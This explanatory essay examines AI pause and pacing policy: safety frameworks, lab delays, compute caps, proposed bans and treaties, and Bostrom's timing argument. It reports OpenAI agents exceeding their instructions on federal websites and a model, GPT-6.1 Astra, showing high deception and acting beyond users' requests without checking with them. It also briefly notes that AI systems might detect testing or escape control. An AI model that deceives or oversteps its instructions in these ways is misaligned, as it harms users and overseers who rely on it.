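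These frameworks depend on tests, because scaling continues until a test gives a reason to stop. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their review of five frameworks from early 2025 or before found that none gave any probabilities or estimated the total risk, including risk from unforeseen dangers. They point out that the operators of a nuclear plant have to understand the plant well enough to survive several unprecedented failures.

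The criticism is fair, although a company that published a figure for the risk of losing control of a model would largely be guessing. Collman and colleagues accept this but still want the guess published so that others can challenge it.

### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. In one small trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous answers and limited how fast data could leave its servers, which would slow down anyone stealing the weights.

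Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as having High capability and turned on the safeguards for that level.

This is the weak precautionary principle in practice. Both companies acted on incomplete evidence and still released the product. A precaution with small drawbacks doesn't need much evidence to justify it. With the earlier values of 100 for a safe model and −10,000 for a dangerous one, safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm but reduce the model's value by 2, mainly by blocking harmless questions from biologists, are worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 4,000. Without safeguards, giving up the model is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds about one in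 100.

### Promises and delays under competition

In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues noticed that it later deleted the promise about finances.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That argument may be right, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment.

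OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, though it had never promised to do so. The first pause, in July, followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

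A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned.

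On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. Because no incident had prompted the delay, it was more clearly precautionary than OpenAI's pauses, which came after something had gone wrong.

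Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition did not prevent all delays, but it seems to have kept them short. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume.

On 18 November, shortly before that announcement, critics signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The critics accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise the company had dropped in February. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

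Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it leads a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this also draws competitors into the race to superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

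The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

The figure is so small because only the big training run stops. Researchers keep looking for better methods, with help from the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find in the meantime. As a rough estimate, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, a six-week delay sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress.

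Other measures delay more capable models more because they apply repeatedly or reduce the research itself. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
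| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that auditors check how each company uses its chips. In their example, a company now uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable. Companies would have to move most of that to serving customers and safety research, leaving far less for experiments.

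*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for the waiting periods, but it uses the same group's model, so it is not an independent check. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. There is no past case to test such a model against.

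The small number is also an incomplete measure of the delay's value, because Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Six weeks that prevented the theft of the weights would be worthwhile even if they postponed nothing. But six weeks is very little time to solve a hard research problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

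### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If competition keeps delays short, an agreement among developers might lengthen them. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

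The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in the strong form of the precautionary principle. But it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is more precise than a general judgement that a model is safe, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability. Auditors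 would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues also think further training may be able to turn today's pretrained models into automated researchers without any improvement in perplexity. The Claude Sonnet models are consistent with this, since they predicted text almost equally well but got increasingly high test scores. Companies could also save up better methods while a limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because a flawed limit could be improved later.

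### Three calls to stop

Others have asked for a halt whether or not the companies agree. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

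In October 2025 the same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement did not call for a halt to other AI development. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

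Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

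### What evidence would lift a ban

The 2023 letter asked labs and outside experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would ensure systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This criminal-court standard is too low for a possible disaster on the scale of the earlier example. A juror who is 95% sure might well convict, but at a 5% chance of danger, training the model in that example is worth −405.

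The 2025 statement set a harder condition for lifting its ban, a consensus that superintelligence is safe. That consensus could not rest on trials of a superintelligent system, because the ban forbids building one. Even if a trial were allowed, it might not show that the system is safe, since the system might recognise that it was being tested.

The evidence would therefore have to be indirect. Researchers might learn to predict from a model's internal workings how it will behave in untested situations. They might also show that they can find faults colleagues have secretly trained into a model. If they kept succeeding as models became more capable, most specialists might eventually be persuaded. But they would still be extrapolating to a system unlike any they had studied, and estimates can be wrong even for much simpler systems, as Boeing's was for the 787's batteries.

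Evidence could justify lifting this ban, but perhaps not for decades. Many supporters think a wait that long would be appropriate. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding.

A ban that also covers precursors makes the evidence harder to get, because researchers then have to learn about advanced models from weaker ones. This loss would grow with time, but for now researchers understand existing models so poorly that they have plenty left to study.

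A ban passed by Congress need not depend on evidence. Unless the law specifies how the ban ends, it lasts until Congress repeals it. Congress could repeal it because of an economic slump, without any new reason to think superintelligence is safe, or keep it after scientists had changed their minds.

### If another country carries on

In September, President Trump gave the most common objection to any halt. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, Condon reported. Amodei partly agrees, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable and insisting that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

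A halt in one country would achieve less if others continued, but that alone does not make racing safer. Suppose an American model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one 4%. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if only China goes ahead, and about 5.9% if both countries do and the risks are independent. Racing makes the world safer only if the winner can stop the loser from building its model or protect everyone from it, which is a much stronger claim than that China would continue.

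American developers also have some room to delay before a rival catches up. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by the whole American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei thinks the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, and that he wants to preserve it with tighter controls on chips.

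A lead of at most a year would be too short for people who think safe superintelligence needs many years of research. Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which is far short of an agreement to stop.

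MIRI argues that nobody would win a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, China's leaders have the same reason to stop as America's, and each side would keep an agreement for its own protection. But both governments would have to believe this. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% and expected the winner to dominate the world might well take the risk.

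### Enforcement and definitions

An agreement would also have to be enforceable. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also require countries to submit any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, to monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would need about five years to reach the training limit, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

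Better training methods would weaken any fixed compute threshold, including these limits, so the draft treaty also restricts research into such methods. That restriction would be harder to verify than the number of chips, because inspectors can't easily find out what a few researchers are trying on a small cluster.

The MIRI limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so it would forbid new models much weaker than those already on sale. Its supporters accept this because nobody knows exactly how much computing a dangerous model needs, and they want to stop well short of that amount. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made a similar complaint about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in November, arguing that its definitions would criminalise today's AI.

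If a law applied only to superintelligence, officials could not be sure that a developer had broken it until the superintelligence existed. Legislators therefore have to forbid traits that appear earlier, and useful products are likely to have some of those traits. Casar's narrower target has the same problem. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering training data and to speed up calculations on their chips, so AI is already helping to improve AI. His waiting period limits when a company may use a new model for such work, so legislators would not have to decide which of these uses count, but they would still have to define a significantly better model.

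### The lives lost by waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. Nick Bostrom makes this argument in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, despite his earlier warnings about losing control of AI.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

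But Bostrom compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most people who want a ban would lift it once they were satisfied that superintelligence was safe. For them, the question is whether each year of delay would do more good than harm. About sixty million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even on Bostrom's terms, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on how fast safety research advances. If a ban brought little progress, ten years of it would reduce existing people's prospects by more than 7%.

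In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to move quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, because safety researchers learn most when they have the real system to study. He warns that poorly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Waiting until then to pause also requires that developers can stop safely at that point. If a system could escape or deceive them during training or testing, the pause would come too late.

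The result is also very different if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who values future people as much as people alive today should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, as comparisons with drugs do. A company that trains a superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone, including healthy young people who would rather wait and people who don't want to live for 1,400 years. But supporters of delay also have to justify it to old and sick people who did not consent to waiting.
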